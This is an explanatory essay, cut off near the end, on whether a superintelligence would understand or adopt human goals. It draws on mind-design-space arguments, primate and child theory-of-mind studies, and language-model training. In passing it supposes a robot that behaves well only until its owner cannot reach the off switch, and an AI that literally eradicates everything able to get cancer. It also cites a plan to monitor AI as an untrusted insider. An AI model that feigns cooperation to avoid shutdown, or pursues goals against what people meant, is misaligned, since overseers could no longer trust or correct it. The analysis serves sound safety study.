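# Would a Superintelligence Understand Human Goals? The Argument from the Space of Possible Minds

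## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of artificial intelligence and AI safety researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would understand human goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. According to AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, a program that beats every chess grandmaster is not a superintelligence if it outperforms humans only at chess.

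People easily infer one another's goals. Someone who sees a neighbour patting his pockets at his front door knows that he has lost his keys and wants to get in. The faculties behind that guess evolved in a social species, and an artificial mind might not have them. Since the 2000s, several writers have argued from this, and from the vast number of possible minds, that we can't assume a superintelligence will think like people or want the same things. Critics answer that any general learner with enough data on human behaviour will learn human goals as it learns about the rest of the world.

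The two sides often argue about different claims. One is that intelligent minds tend to resemble human minds, another is that a superintelligence would understand human goals, and a third is that it would adopt them. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### The jigsaw

An owner tells her household robot to clear the dining table, which has a half-finished jigsaw on it. She does not mention the jigsaw because it does not occur to her that anyone would need to be told to leave it alone.

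The robot may fail to foresee that she will mind, and tip the pieces into their box. It may predict her objection word for word and tip them in anyway, because the objection carries no weight in its choice of actions. Or it may foresee the objection and clear only the cups, leaving the jigsaw in place. The first two cases leave the same bare table, so an observer who sees only the table cannot tell whether the robot failed to foresee her objection or gave it no weight.

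From here on, understanding human goals means being able to predict what people want, what they meant by a request and what they would object to. Adopting human goals means being motivated to bring about what people want. The indifferent robot understands human goals but has not adopted them.

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) begins with a similar case, in which a robot has to tidy a desk where somebody has built an elaborate Lego sports car. The researchers collected photographs of 70 cluttered surfaces and asked five people per object to choose the best of five ways of dealing with it. On average, the annotators agreed only 67% of the time. Common sense therefore cannot reveal everything an owner wants. A wrong guess about such an object would not show that the robot was alien, because it might simply have needed to ask.

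The table does offer clues, though. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that an instruction covers what to do but omits the much larger set of things not to do. They add that a room where people have been living already contains evidence of their preferences. For example, if a fragile vase still stands in a busy room, the people there have probably been walking around it on purpose. A half-finished jigsaw is similar evidence, since pieces do not join up by accident.

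### Minds as points in a space

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, evolved or built. Writers picture each mind as a point, with similar minds closer together. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credits the phrase "the space of possible minds" to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman and includes in it Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but didn't, and every AI that anyone might build. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, places all of humanity in a small and fairly tight cluster. His example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different but whose brains an observer might be unable to tell apart side by side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, draws the cluster as a tiny dot.

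The picture is useful, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between minds. Bostrom describes Arendt and Hill as close in neural architecture "at least", and he grants in a footnote that differences which look small can matter a great deal to how a brain works. Someone who compared minds by their opinions or sense of humour would get different distances. So when someone says two minds are close, it is fair to ask in what respect.

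The clustering claim is that intelligent minds, however produced, tend to resemble human minds. Because it describes a tendency, one counterexample would not refute it. On the opposing side, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* warns that a statement about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a statement about at least one. The claims that matter in practice fall between these two in scope, because they are about the minds people are likely to build.

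A prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence about the case at hand. Suppose that the robot, new to the house, gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that this owner would mind losing her jigsaw. It then sees that somebody has sorted the loose pieces by colour, which it expects to find in 60% of homes where the owner minds and in 10% of homes where the owner does not. The probability that she minds rises to (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1), which is 0.96. Kwon and colleagues use the word similarly when they describe common sense as a prior over robot behaviour, for occasions when the robot has no feedback from the particular person. A prior over mind designs assigns a probability to each possible mind before anything is known about the particular one that somebody will build.

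### Reading others, and wanting things

Social cognition is the set of mental abilities that an animal or person uses to understand and deal with others. These range from noticing that a conversation is over to recognising that someone who says the room is arctic is asking for heating. Theory of mind is one part of social cognition. It is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), a test of household robots in simulated homes, gives an example. One resident has a rotten apple thrown away while another is out. The second comes home and asks the robot to fetch the apple from the kitchen. To answer well, the robot has to distinguish the fact that the apple is gone from her belief that it is still there.

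Models can be better at some parts of social cognition than others. Kim and colleagues tested the best model from each of six developers and found an average pass rate of 87.4% when the robot had to remember and apply someone's preferences, but 66.1% when it had to track what people knew or believed. The residents were simulated, and the researchers caution that such scores do not establish reliability in real homes. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful about using the word "understand" without saying what is understood. A robot might know that its owner loves jigsaws but not realize she thinks it has already been told to leave this one alone.

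A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom gives deliberately strange examples, such as an AI whose only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate decimals of pi forever. Such an AI would also seek computers, but only as a means to that goal. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

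This distinction makes the jigsaw example harder to interpret. A robot might leave the pieces alone only because its owner would get angry and switch it off. It would then behave just like a robot that cared about her wishes, until she could no longer reach the switch. Bostrom warns more generally against relying on an agent that behaves well because good behaviour currently serves some other end. Leaving the jigsaw alone is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the robot has adopted its owner's goals.

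### Why each claim can be true alone

Minds that closely resemble each other still misread each other every day. A houseguest with an ordinary human brain, from a place where nobody does jigsaws, could mistake the loose pieces for rubbish. Resemblance does not bring goodwill either, since burglars have human minds. A superintelligence with thoroughly human passions might be ambitious and spiteful.

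An agent can also understand a goal without adopting it. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* offers an analogy from biology. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to offspring, but they still use contraception. The analogy is loose, since natural selection has no mind or intentions. But it shows that a creature can understand what a process shaped it to do without resembling that process or feeling a duty to go along with it.

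The clearest case of adoption without understanding comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or skill. More knowledge would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Serving somebody also doesn't require being like them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want them to do, as the ants themselves would conceive of it. These humans are helpless when an infectious disease strikes because they never developed a theory of infectious disease.

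This independence has a limit. Christiano concedes that if an assistant cannot recognise its employer or communicate with him at all, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. Before it can try to help, the assistant must at least grasp that there is a person who wants something. Beyond that, it can be wrong about nearly everything and still be trying to help.

Logical independence means only that no claim entails another; evidence for one can still be relevant to the rest. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares list a chain of reasoning they have often met: a sufficiently smart AI would truly understand the pain of others, and would therefore care about it. The step from understanding to caring, which separates the indifferent robot from the considerate one, needs an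 argument. Some philosophers think they have one. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) argues that a superintelligence can reliably benefit people only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals that can fail; that a reliably friendly superintelligence must be a rational agent; and that, if Kant is right, the values of rational agents converge. The argument depends on Kant being right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more modest connection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being moved by it, and argues only that grasping such concepts early makes them more likely to shape the system's motivations.

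### How developers make a language model

Carlsmith's point and most of the recent evidence concern language models, so it helps to know how developers make them. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, are numbers. Training begins with predicting human text. The network receives a stretch of writing and gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. An algorithm then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true continuation. (The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred.) The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet a good assistant.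 In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller collection of examples that show the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human ratings, from a second model that imitates human raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation while the model is in use, more than from larger models alone.

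The order of the training stages matters to the dispute because a network learns something about how people react before anyone rewards it for being considerate. It needs that knowledge to predict, for example, how a story continues after a robot has swept away somebody's jigsaw. The stages probably don't divide neatly into a first that supplies understanding and later ones that supply motivation, since fine-tuning can also teach facts about people, and a network that has learned to continue human writing may have picked up some of the writers' habits. Predicting what people write about their wants is also not quite the same as predicting what they want.

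### What hangs on the answer

If intelligence brings understanding with it, the remaining problem is motivation. Nobody would need to explain to a superintelligence that jigsaws matter to people, but its developers would still have to make it care. AISafety.info describes a system instructed to eradicate cancer that does so by eradicating everything that could develop cancer, knowing that nobody intended this. More intelligence would not correct that behavior and would only make the system more effective at it.

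If intelligence does not automatically bring an understanding of human goals, even a well-meaning system could do great harm. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) locates the difficulty in grasping what people intend, which it treats as a problem that requires an understanding of intelligence itself. The column opens with "Do What I Mean", an old computer command that tried to work out what a user had intended by a faulty instruction.

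In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend different remedies for misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know it will cause harm. For example, an AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Against mistakes they recommend more capable systems, ordinary testing, gradual release, automatic checks on the safety of actions, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Against misalignment they recommend better supervision during training and, if that fails, treating the AI as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on its access. They use "knowingly" broadly, so a system that training has taught to sincerely believe some harmful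 act is good still counts as misaligned.

The DeepMind researchers leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment. But they are writing about systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they defer the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

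## Evolved social understanding and the first maps of possible minds, 1976 to 2002

The idea that people evolved specific mental abilities for understanding one another comes from psychologists and animal behaviour researchers, most of whom were studying monkeys, apes and children.

### Why apes need to be clever

Humphrey (1976) opens *The social function of intellect* by observing that apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories, but he had yet to hear of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. Even the way chimpanzees fish for termites with a probe looked to him like trial and error plus copying. Natural selection tends to remove abilities that an animal never needs, so something else in an ape's life had to require that reasoning.

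Humphrey's answer was other apes. He suggests that Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult when Friday turned up. Each animal in a group gains from holding the group together and from outmanoeuvring the others. It has to predict how they will respond to its moves while they predict its responses to theirs, so it needs to plan ahead like a chess player. Because its rivals belong to the same breeding population, any heritable gain in cunning spreads. The next generation then needs more cunning to get ahead, a process Humphrey calls a ratchet.

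Humphrey adds that social life, unlike chess, involves what he calls sympathy, a tendency of social animals to identify with a partner and so to make the partner's goals partly their own. This differs from understanding a rival well enough to predict its next move. He suggests that sympathy is probably an adaptation in its own right, and does not derive it from skill at prediction.

He also expects a mind suited to social life to make mistakes outside it. People bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice, and a gambler keeps betting on red as if persistence might eventually persuade the roulette wheel.

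The evidence for Humphrey's hypothesis was thin in 1976. The hypothesis predicts that more socially complex species will be more intelligent, but Humphrey named wolves and orang-utans as possible exceptions. There was also no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

### A chimpanzee watches television

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes purposes and beliefs to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions.

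Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high, too far away, behind a box, or behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer froze the tape near the end, handed her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he couldn't give her cues. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem. In one problem from a later series, a man shivered beside a heater that had gone out, and she had to choose a burning paper wick over an unlit one and a burnt-out one. She made one error in the twelve choices in that series, picking a twisted key that was hard to tell from a straight one in a small photograph.

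Sarah might have understood what the man wanted and knew, but she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence, or putting herself in his place and picking what she would do. Premack and Woodruff call the last of these the empathy view, and they tested it by changing the actor. One set of tapes featured Keith, her favourite trainer, and another featured "Bill", for whom she showed no affection. The photographs now included mishaps, such as the actor lying on the floor with the cement blocks strewn over him. Sarah chose the good outcome all eight times for Keith, but only two times out of eight for Bill.

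If Sarah had been choosing what she would do herself, her choices should not have depended on the actor. The result counts against that version of empathy, but it doesn't show that she had any idea what Bill believed, because she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen to him. A further test compared a young child with an adult on six tasks to find out whether she understood what others know. The researchers learned little from it, because Sarah expected both to succeed about equally often, and they recalled too late that children of four and a half can do all six tasks.

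### Sally's marble

To show that a subject is tracking someone's beliefs, an experimenter needs a case in which the belief is false. Otherwise the subject can predict the person's behaviour from how things actually are. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a puppet play for children in which a character holds a false belief, and *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it.

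The child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. To answer "in the basket", the child has to set aside her own knowledge that the marble has moved. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. Each child goes through the scene twice, with a new hiding place the second time, and passes only by correctly saying where Sally will look both times.

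| Group | Children | Average age | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children with no diagnosis | 27 | about 4½ | 23 (85%) |
| Children with Down's syndrome | 14 | about 11 | 12 (86%) |
| Autistic children | 20 | about 12 | 4 (20%) |

Every child answered the two checking questions correctly. The autistic children also had higher average mental ages than the children with Down's syndrome, on both verbal and non-verbal tests, so a general lack of ability can't easily explain the gap. Baron-Cohen and colleagues took this as evidence that the capacity to attribute beliefs can be impaired while many other abilities remain intact, as one would expect if it were partly a separate faculty. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a later control that replaces the belief with a photograph of a scene that has since changed. Autistic children tend to do well on it, which suggests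 that they have more difficulty understanding minds than outdated representations in general.

The test is an imprecise measure of whether a child understands belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and realise that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. A child could fail for any of these reasons. Other researchers have since reported signs of false-belief understanding in infants of 15 months, years before children pass the spoken version. Four of the twenty autistic children passed, so even the original result was not evidence that autistic children entirely lack this understanding. The test has nevertheless become the standard one, and researchers have more recently given versions of it to language models.

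### Running your own mind, or applying what you have learned

How does anybody get the right answer about Sally? There are two main accounts, and they have very different consequences for machines.

On the simulation account, you use your own mind as a model of hers. You pretend to have seen what Sally saw and to want what she wants, let your ordinary decision-making run on those pretend inputs, and attribute the result to her instead of acting on it. You need no explicit knowledge of how decision-making works, because you have a working specimen in your head. On the theory account, you apply generalisations that you have picked up, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. (The terminology is a nuisance here. "Theory of mind" is the name of the ability, whichever account of it is right.)

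A guest who simulates the owner of the half-finished jigsaw imagines having spent three evenings on it and finds the thought of losing it annoying. A guest who relies on theory knows that people dislike having unfinished work undone. Both leave the puzzle alone, so an observer couldn't tell which guest was using which method.

Simulation becomes less reliable when the two minds are unlike, because it works to the extent that they would turn the same inputs into the same output. A robot without attachment to its own projects could imagine losing the jigsaw, find that it did not mind, and wrongly conclude that the owner would not mind either. Learned generalisations do not depend on any resemblance. An astronomer can predict a comet without being like one, and a capable learner with enough examples of human behaviour could in principle predict people the same way.

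Simulators can correct for differences between themselves and others. But Premack and Woodruff noted in a footnote that if the chimpanzee picks what she would do *if she were a three-year-old child*, she must already know what a three-year-old knows, and it is no longer clear how her empathy differs from a theory of mind. The less alike the two minds are, the more the simulator must rely on knowledge about the other. A learner could also combine the two approaches by building a working model of a human mind from data and then running it. This is a kind of simulation, but the learner need not otherwise resemble a person.

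So the argument that an artificial mind would fail to understand people is most persuasive if humans rely mainly on simulation and no other method would work. Whether humans rely mainly on simulation is a question about human psychology, but whether another method would work is a question about what can be learned, which experiments on children and apes can't settle.

### A specialised organ or an acquired skill

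The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave the evolutionary view its general form in 1992. They described the mind as a large collection of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by a problem that recurred in ancestral life. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), they compared the study of organisms to reverse engineering, where one expects many different parts and no single principle behind them all.

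On this view, understanding people and understanding objects would depend on separate mechanisms. In *Studies of Theory of Mind*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in children with Asperger syndrome. These children did at least as well as other children on problems about physical causes, but worse at reading mental states.

Another argument concerns how children learn about mental states. Leslie (1994) asks how preschoolers can do this at all, since nobody can point to a belief as they can point to a dog. He reasons that if four-year-olds everywhere come to recognize the same invisible states, something in the brain must direct their attention to them.

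Others, including the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, argue that people learn much of mind reading from other people, as they learn to read print. Literacy is not an evolved faculty, yet it depends on particular brain areas and some children have a specific difficulty with it. A selective deficit in mind reading therefore does not prove that the ability is innate. Deaf children with hearing parents often encounter sign language late, and they tend to pass false-belief tests later than deaf children whose parents sign from the start. This more direct evidence suggests that conversation about what people think and want matters a good deal.

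Both views can be partly right if people inherit a bias towards faces and intentions but learn most of the concepts from their culture. But the more that comes from culture and language, the less an artificial learner lacks by not having evolved, because those are the parts people write down. Even a wholly innate human faculty would show only that children need innate help, and children hear far less language than a machine can read.

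### Apes, jays and octopuses

Studies of other species can help test the evolutionary premise. Thirty years after the study of Sarah, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others see and know, but that no evidence yet showed that they understand false beliefs.

Newer work has changed the last part. Kano et al. (2019) let apes explore an unfamiliar barrier that was opaque for some of them and see-through for others. All of them then watched a video in which an actor saw somebody hide an object under one of two boxes. While the actor was behind the same barrier, the object was moved and then taken away. Eye tracking showed that only the apes who knew the barrier as opaque looked to the old hiding place in anticipation of the actor's mistake. They had never seen how anybody else behaved behind such a barrier, so they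 must have drawn on their own experience of it. This looks like simulation, but it isn't conclusive, because an ape could also learn from its own experience that the barrier blocks sight and then apply that fact to others as a piece of theory.

Apes can't show that intelligent minds converge, because they are our relatives and share abilities with us through inheritance. Christopher Krupenye, one of the researchers, told Discover Wildlife that such results help to establish what was already present in the common ancestor of humans and other apes 6 to 9 million years ago.

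The crow family is a better test because its line and ours separated more than 300 million years ago. Western scrub jays hide food and steal one another's stores. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton found that jays that had been watched while hiding food later moved it to new places when alone, but only if they had stolen from other jays themselves. This suggests that similar pressures can produce similar social skills in very different brains, which gives some support to the clustering claim, at least for evolved animals that compete in groups. It is harder to say whether a jay represents another jay's intentions or follows a narrower rule about being watched.

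Octopuses are a problem for any strong reading of Humphrey's thesis, because they solve puzzles and open jars although most of them live alone. Humphrey's orang-utans, which are clever and comparatively solitary, are a milder case. Both suggest that considerable intelligence can develop without much social life, so an intelligent machine might have poor social instincts. They don't show that such a machine would stay ignorant of people, because it could learn about them from written records, which octopuses have never been able to study.

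### Sloman's map

Comparisons like these are hard to fit on a single scale from mindless to human. Aaron Sloman had proposed a better arrangement in his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces later attempts to classify minds from that essay onward.

Sloman expected to find many boundaries of different kinds among possible minds. A creature may be able to learn but not to plan, or to plan but not to think about its own plans, and each such ability marks a separate division. Philosophers had often looked for a single line between things with minds and things without, and disagreed about where to draw it. Sloman thought that replacing the line with a smooth continuum was no improvement. He thought the useful task was to survey the possible designs and work out what each allows.

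In later work Sloman paired this space of designs with a space of niches, meaning sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. No architecture is the right one, since several can succeed in the same niche in different ways. Comparing them usually yields a list of trade-offs instead of a ranking.

The pairing makes the clustering claim easier to judge. Jays and apes occupy overlapping niches, so it is unsurprising that they share some abilities, however much their brains differ. A household robot's niche is full of people, so any design that does well there must cope with what people want, but by Sloman's reasoning it need not do so the way humans do. Sloman was interested in the structure of the space of possible minds and, unlike Yudkowsky between 2006 and 2009, drew no conclusion about danger from its size.

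### Drives that nobody put there

Yudkowsky first approached the question through evolutionary psychology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length proposal for designing an AI whose actions benefit people, he argues at length against the assumption that such an AI would have human motives. He says our instincts about other minds are accurate only for human minds. Humans were the only intelligent beings around when those instincts evolved, so nothing built into them limits their use to human minds.

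His main example is a punch on the nose. A person who is punched feels adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking. He imagines that a young AI would note that a fist had hit its nose and resolve not to stand there next time. A slightly more experienced one would infer that the attacker wanted this outcome, and politely ask him to stop wanting it. To decide to hit back, the AI would have to work out that the attacker is hostile to it, and not to its memory chips or the city traffic it manages. It would also have to see that retaliation discourages future attacks, and that it would work on this kind of attacker. People skip this reasoning because natural selection made retaliation a reflex.

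Yudkowsky, following Tooby and Cosmides, calls the retaliation instinct a complex functional adaptation, a mechanism with many interdependent parts that natural selection assembled bit by bit. He says such mechanisms do not appear in source code by themselves. An AI might retaliate if that served its goals, but it would feel no need to. He extends the point to selfishness. Because selection acts mainly on individuals, evolved creatures have goals centred on themselves, but an AI has such goals only if something puts them there.

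People repeatedly told Eliezer Yudkowsky that a self-modifying AI would notice that retaliation is useful and, for efficiency, give itself the instinct. He replied that a brain has to prepare its responses in advance because neurons fire only around 200 times a second. A processor that runs at two billion steps a second can work out the case for retaliation each time the situation arises. An instinct would save it almost no time and would sometimes make it retaliate when doing so worked against its goals.

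Yudkowsky used this argument to deny that an AI would resemble humans, but not to deny that it could understand them. He expected the AI to have read archives of the internet and found thousands, if not millions, of hints that humans punch back. A more advanced AI would know all about friendship and hostility without sharing them.

The argument assumes that an AI is a program people write, and that it treats human text as something to look up. In another footnote, Yudkowsky allows that a fairly stupid AI could retrieve "punch back" from human literature, though it might equally burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. He treats this as an oddity, but copied reactions are an obvious thing to expect from a language model, whose weights come from predicting human text. His reasoning shows that human drives in an AI would need a cause, but not that evolution is the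 only possible cause.

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky explains why people are so easily misled about other kinds of minds. Suppose that an eye needs five genes, and that each is present, independently, in 20% of the population. Only 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125 people, would inherit all five and have a complete eye. Complex adaptations therefore have to be nearly universal within a species, and the differences between people are what he calls a surface froth. This shared design is presumably also why people can understand one another so well by simulation. But it means that even somebody who has known a thousand people has seen only a very small sample of possible minds, and Yudkowsky concludes that humans "are not good examples of minds-in-general".

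The same text includes a reason to be careful with this conclusion. Yudkowsky cites evidence from patients with brain damage that the circuitry for recognizing faces also helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of any sort. If so, a designer who left it out because it seemed useful only to a social primate would have removed something of general use. Deciding whether a faculty is peculiar to humans or needed by any intelligent system takes evidence about that faculty, and the fact that it evolved is not enough.

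## The argument from the size of mind design space, 2006 to 2009

In August 2006 Yudkowsky completed a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Oxford University Press published two years later. Yudkowsky (2006) opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. During 2008 and the first weeks of 2009 he developed the chapter's ideas in short essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, which he thought included expecting other minds to be human. In *Minds*, an introduction to the later book edition of the essays, Bensinger describes Yudkowsky's work on AI as a major reason for his interest in human rationality.

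### Why people are built alike

The argument starts with sexual reproduction. If the genes for a complex organ were scattered across a population, such as the five needed for a hypothetical eye, chance would rarely bring them together in one individual. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) calculates that if an adaptation needs six genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in a million has all six.

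He then explains how such machinery can evolve. Suppose that gene B is useful only in a body that also has gene A. While A is rare, most bodies with B lack A, so natural selection hardly favours B. Once nearly everybody has A, B helps nearly everybody who carries it, so it spreads. Gene C, which needs both, can then spread in the same way. Each part becomes almost universal before selection favours the next, so a mechanism with dozens of parts belongs to the whole species. Yudkowsky concludes that there can't be any X-Men, because no mutant could have an elaborate working organ that the rest of humanity lacks.

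Tooby and Cosmides, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), explain how this is compatible with every person being genetically and biochemically unique. Genes vary a great deal, but sexual reproduction reshuffles them in every generation and would break up any complex mechanism whose parts were not common to nearly everyone.

Yudkowsky allows one exception to the rule, the difference between the sexes, since neither sex can drive the other to extinction. His readers proposed more. The commenter razib suggested that some personality types do well only while they are rare, which would keep several types in the population indefinitely. Another, Tyler, pointed out that gene B can still spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A, if B does no harm in everyone else, although selection for it is five times weaker. Other readers defended the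 rule, noting that familiar cases such as blood types involve single genes, and that every member of a species can carry the instructions for two body plans and switch on only one.

The rule probably still holds as a generalisation about complex machinery, but it implies less about individuals than one might hope. One commenter observed that even if pity is a universal human mechanism, a particular person can feel anything from none to a great deal of it.

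### Consulting your own brain

People with similar brains can predict one another by using their own brains to simulate each other's. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Humans in Funny Suits*, calls this "empathic inference" and argues that people have little alternative, since nobody models a friend's brain neuron by neuron. He thinks a physical system as complicated as a brain, but unlike your own, would take lifetimes of scientific work to understand.

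The problem is that this method will produce an answer about anything. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky doubts that the artists reasoned that a giant insect would desire a human woman because all minds have similar tastes. They probably didn't think about the insect's mind at all. They found the woman attractive and took this to be a property of the woman that any insect would notice. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for this kind of mistake, in which people confuse a fact about their own state of mind with a fact about the world.

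Yudkowsky then imagines someone objecting that a male bug would prefer female bugs. The artist replies that human skin is nicer and softer than a shell, so advanced aliens would notice this and re-engineer themselves to like it. They might be able to, but a creature that likes shells has no reason to want different tastes. The artist has only moved the human preference from the aliens' tastes to their reasons for changing them, where it is harder to notice. Yudkowsky warns that every additional step in such an argument is another opportunity to make this mistake.

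He also cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects firmly stated that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which God saved people from drowning, they tended to put him in one place, dealing with one task at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same kind of mistake, though less often. The experiment is good evidence that people humanise a machine while denying that it is human, but it doesn't measure how wrong their predictions about a real machine would be.

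An economist among the commenters thought the warning not to assume that aliens are like us was too general to be of much use. It makes people less certain about everything, when telling them which features they are likely to get wrong would improve their predictions. The complaint is fair. Sexual taste is an easy case because its evolutionary purpose is so specific. It is much less obvious whether an alien would be curious or make plans, and the example of the bug-eyed monster doesn't help answer that question.

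### From the human dot outwards

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a map of mind design space. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, and a slightly larger one around it contains all biological life. The rest of the map consists of other possible minds. The map lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes, which he defines as systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. For example, very few arrangements of a car's atoms make a working car, so whatever finds one of them is an optimisation process. Natural selection belongs in the larger space but not on the map, because it builds complicated machinery without having a mind.

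In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) redraws the inner regions. An ellipse around the human dot now holds "transhuman" minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still people in some recognisable sense. A wider region holds the "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into, and beyond it are minds too odd to count even as posthuman.

The first map groups humans with their biological relatives, including many organisms that most people would not say have minds, while the second groups humans with whatever they might become. A commenter asked where cats go, and suggested placing them close to humans because the two species share so many brain structures. That placement fits the first map well, but it is not obvious where cats would go on the second.

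Yudkowsky supports the map with an example from molecular biology. ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that helps supply cells with energy, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Once other parts of an organism depend on a gene, most changes to it break something, so evolution preserves it. Artificial minds would not share such parts through a common ancestor, so Yudkowsky thinks two of them could have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

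Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought this argument for it was bad. ATP synthase is a building block, and very different things can be built from the same blocks. He parodied the argument by saying that all English documents use the word "the", so two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. Goetz is right that sharing parts does not make two things alike in the respects that matter. A petunia shares your ATP synthase, but a machine that could hold a conversation would resemble you more in every way that bears on predicting its behaviour, even if it shared none of your molecules.

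Natural selection better illustrates how unlike us a powerful designer can be. According to the 2006 chapter, many biologists before the 1960s expected it to produce all sorts of nice results and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. Yudkowsky returned to this in his August 2008 essay "Anthropomorphic Optimism". Some of those biologists had believed that animals limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their food supply. In the 1970s, Michael Wade tested selection for small groups by repeatedly breeding from the groups of flour beetles with the fewest adults. The beetles ate more of one another's eggs and larvae instead of limiting their breeding.

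A person trying to keep numbers down would hardly think of that solution, and would probably reject it if they did. Natural selection has no sense of decency to rule it out. But by Yudkowsky's own classification, natural selection is not a mind, and it never learns anything about people. The beetle example shows that an optimisation process can reach a stated target by a horrible route, but it doesn't show that a system able to learn what people find horrible would fail to learn it.

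### Raising a machine as one raises a child

One proposed way around the problem was to bring up a young AI kindly, since children who receive affection often become affectionate. Yudkowsky replied to this proposal in "Detached Lever Fallacy" on 31 July 2008. The title refers to someone who sees a lever operate a machine, breaks it off and carries it away, expecting it to work without the rest of the machine.

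His biological comparison is an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. It needs more inherited machinery than an animal that always grows one, because it must also detect the cold and grow fur in response. Without that extra machinery, cold weather would not thicken its coat. Similarly, kind treatment makes a child kind only because the child's brain already contains mechanisms that respond to kindness in that way. A machine without those mechanisms could receive the same treatment and be no kinder afterwards.

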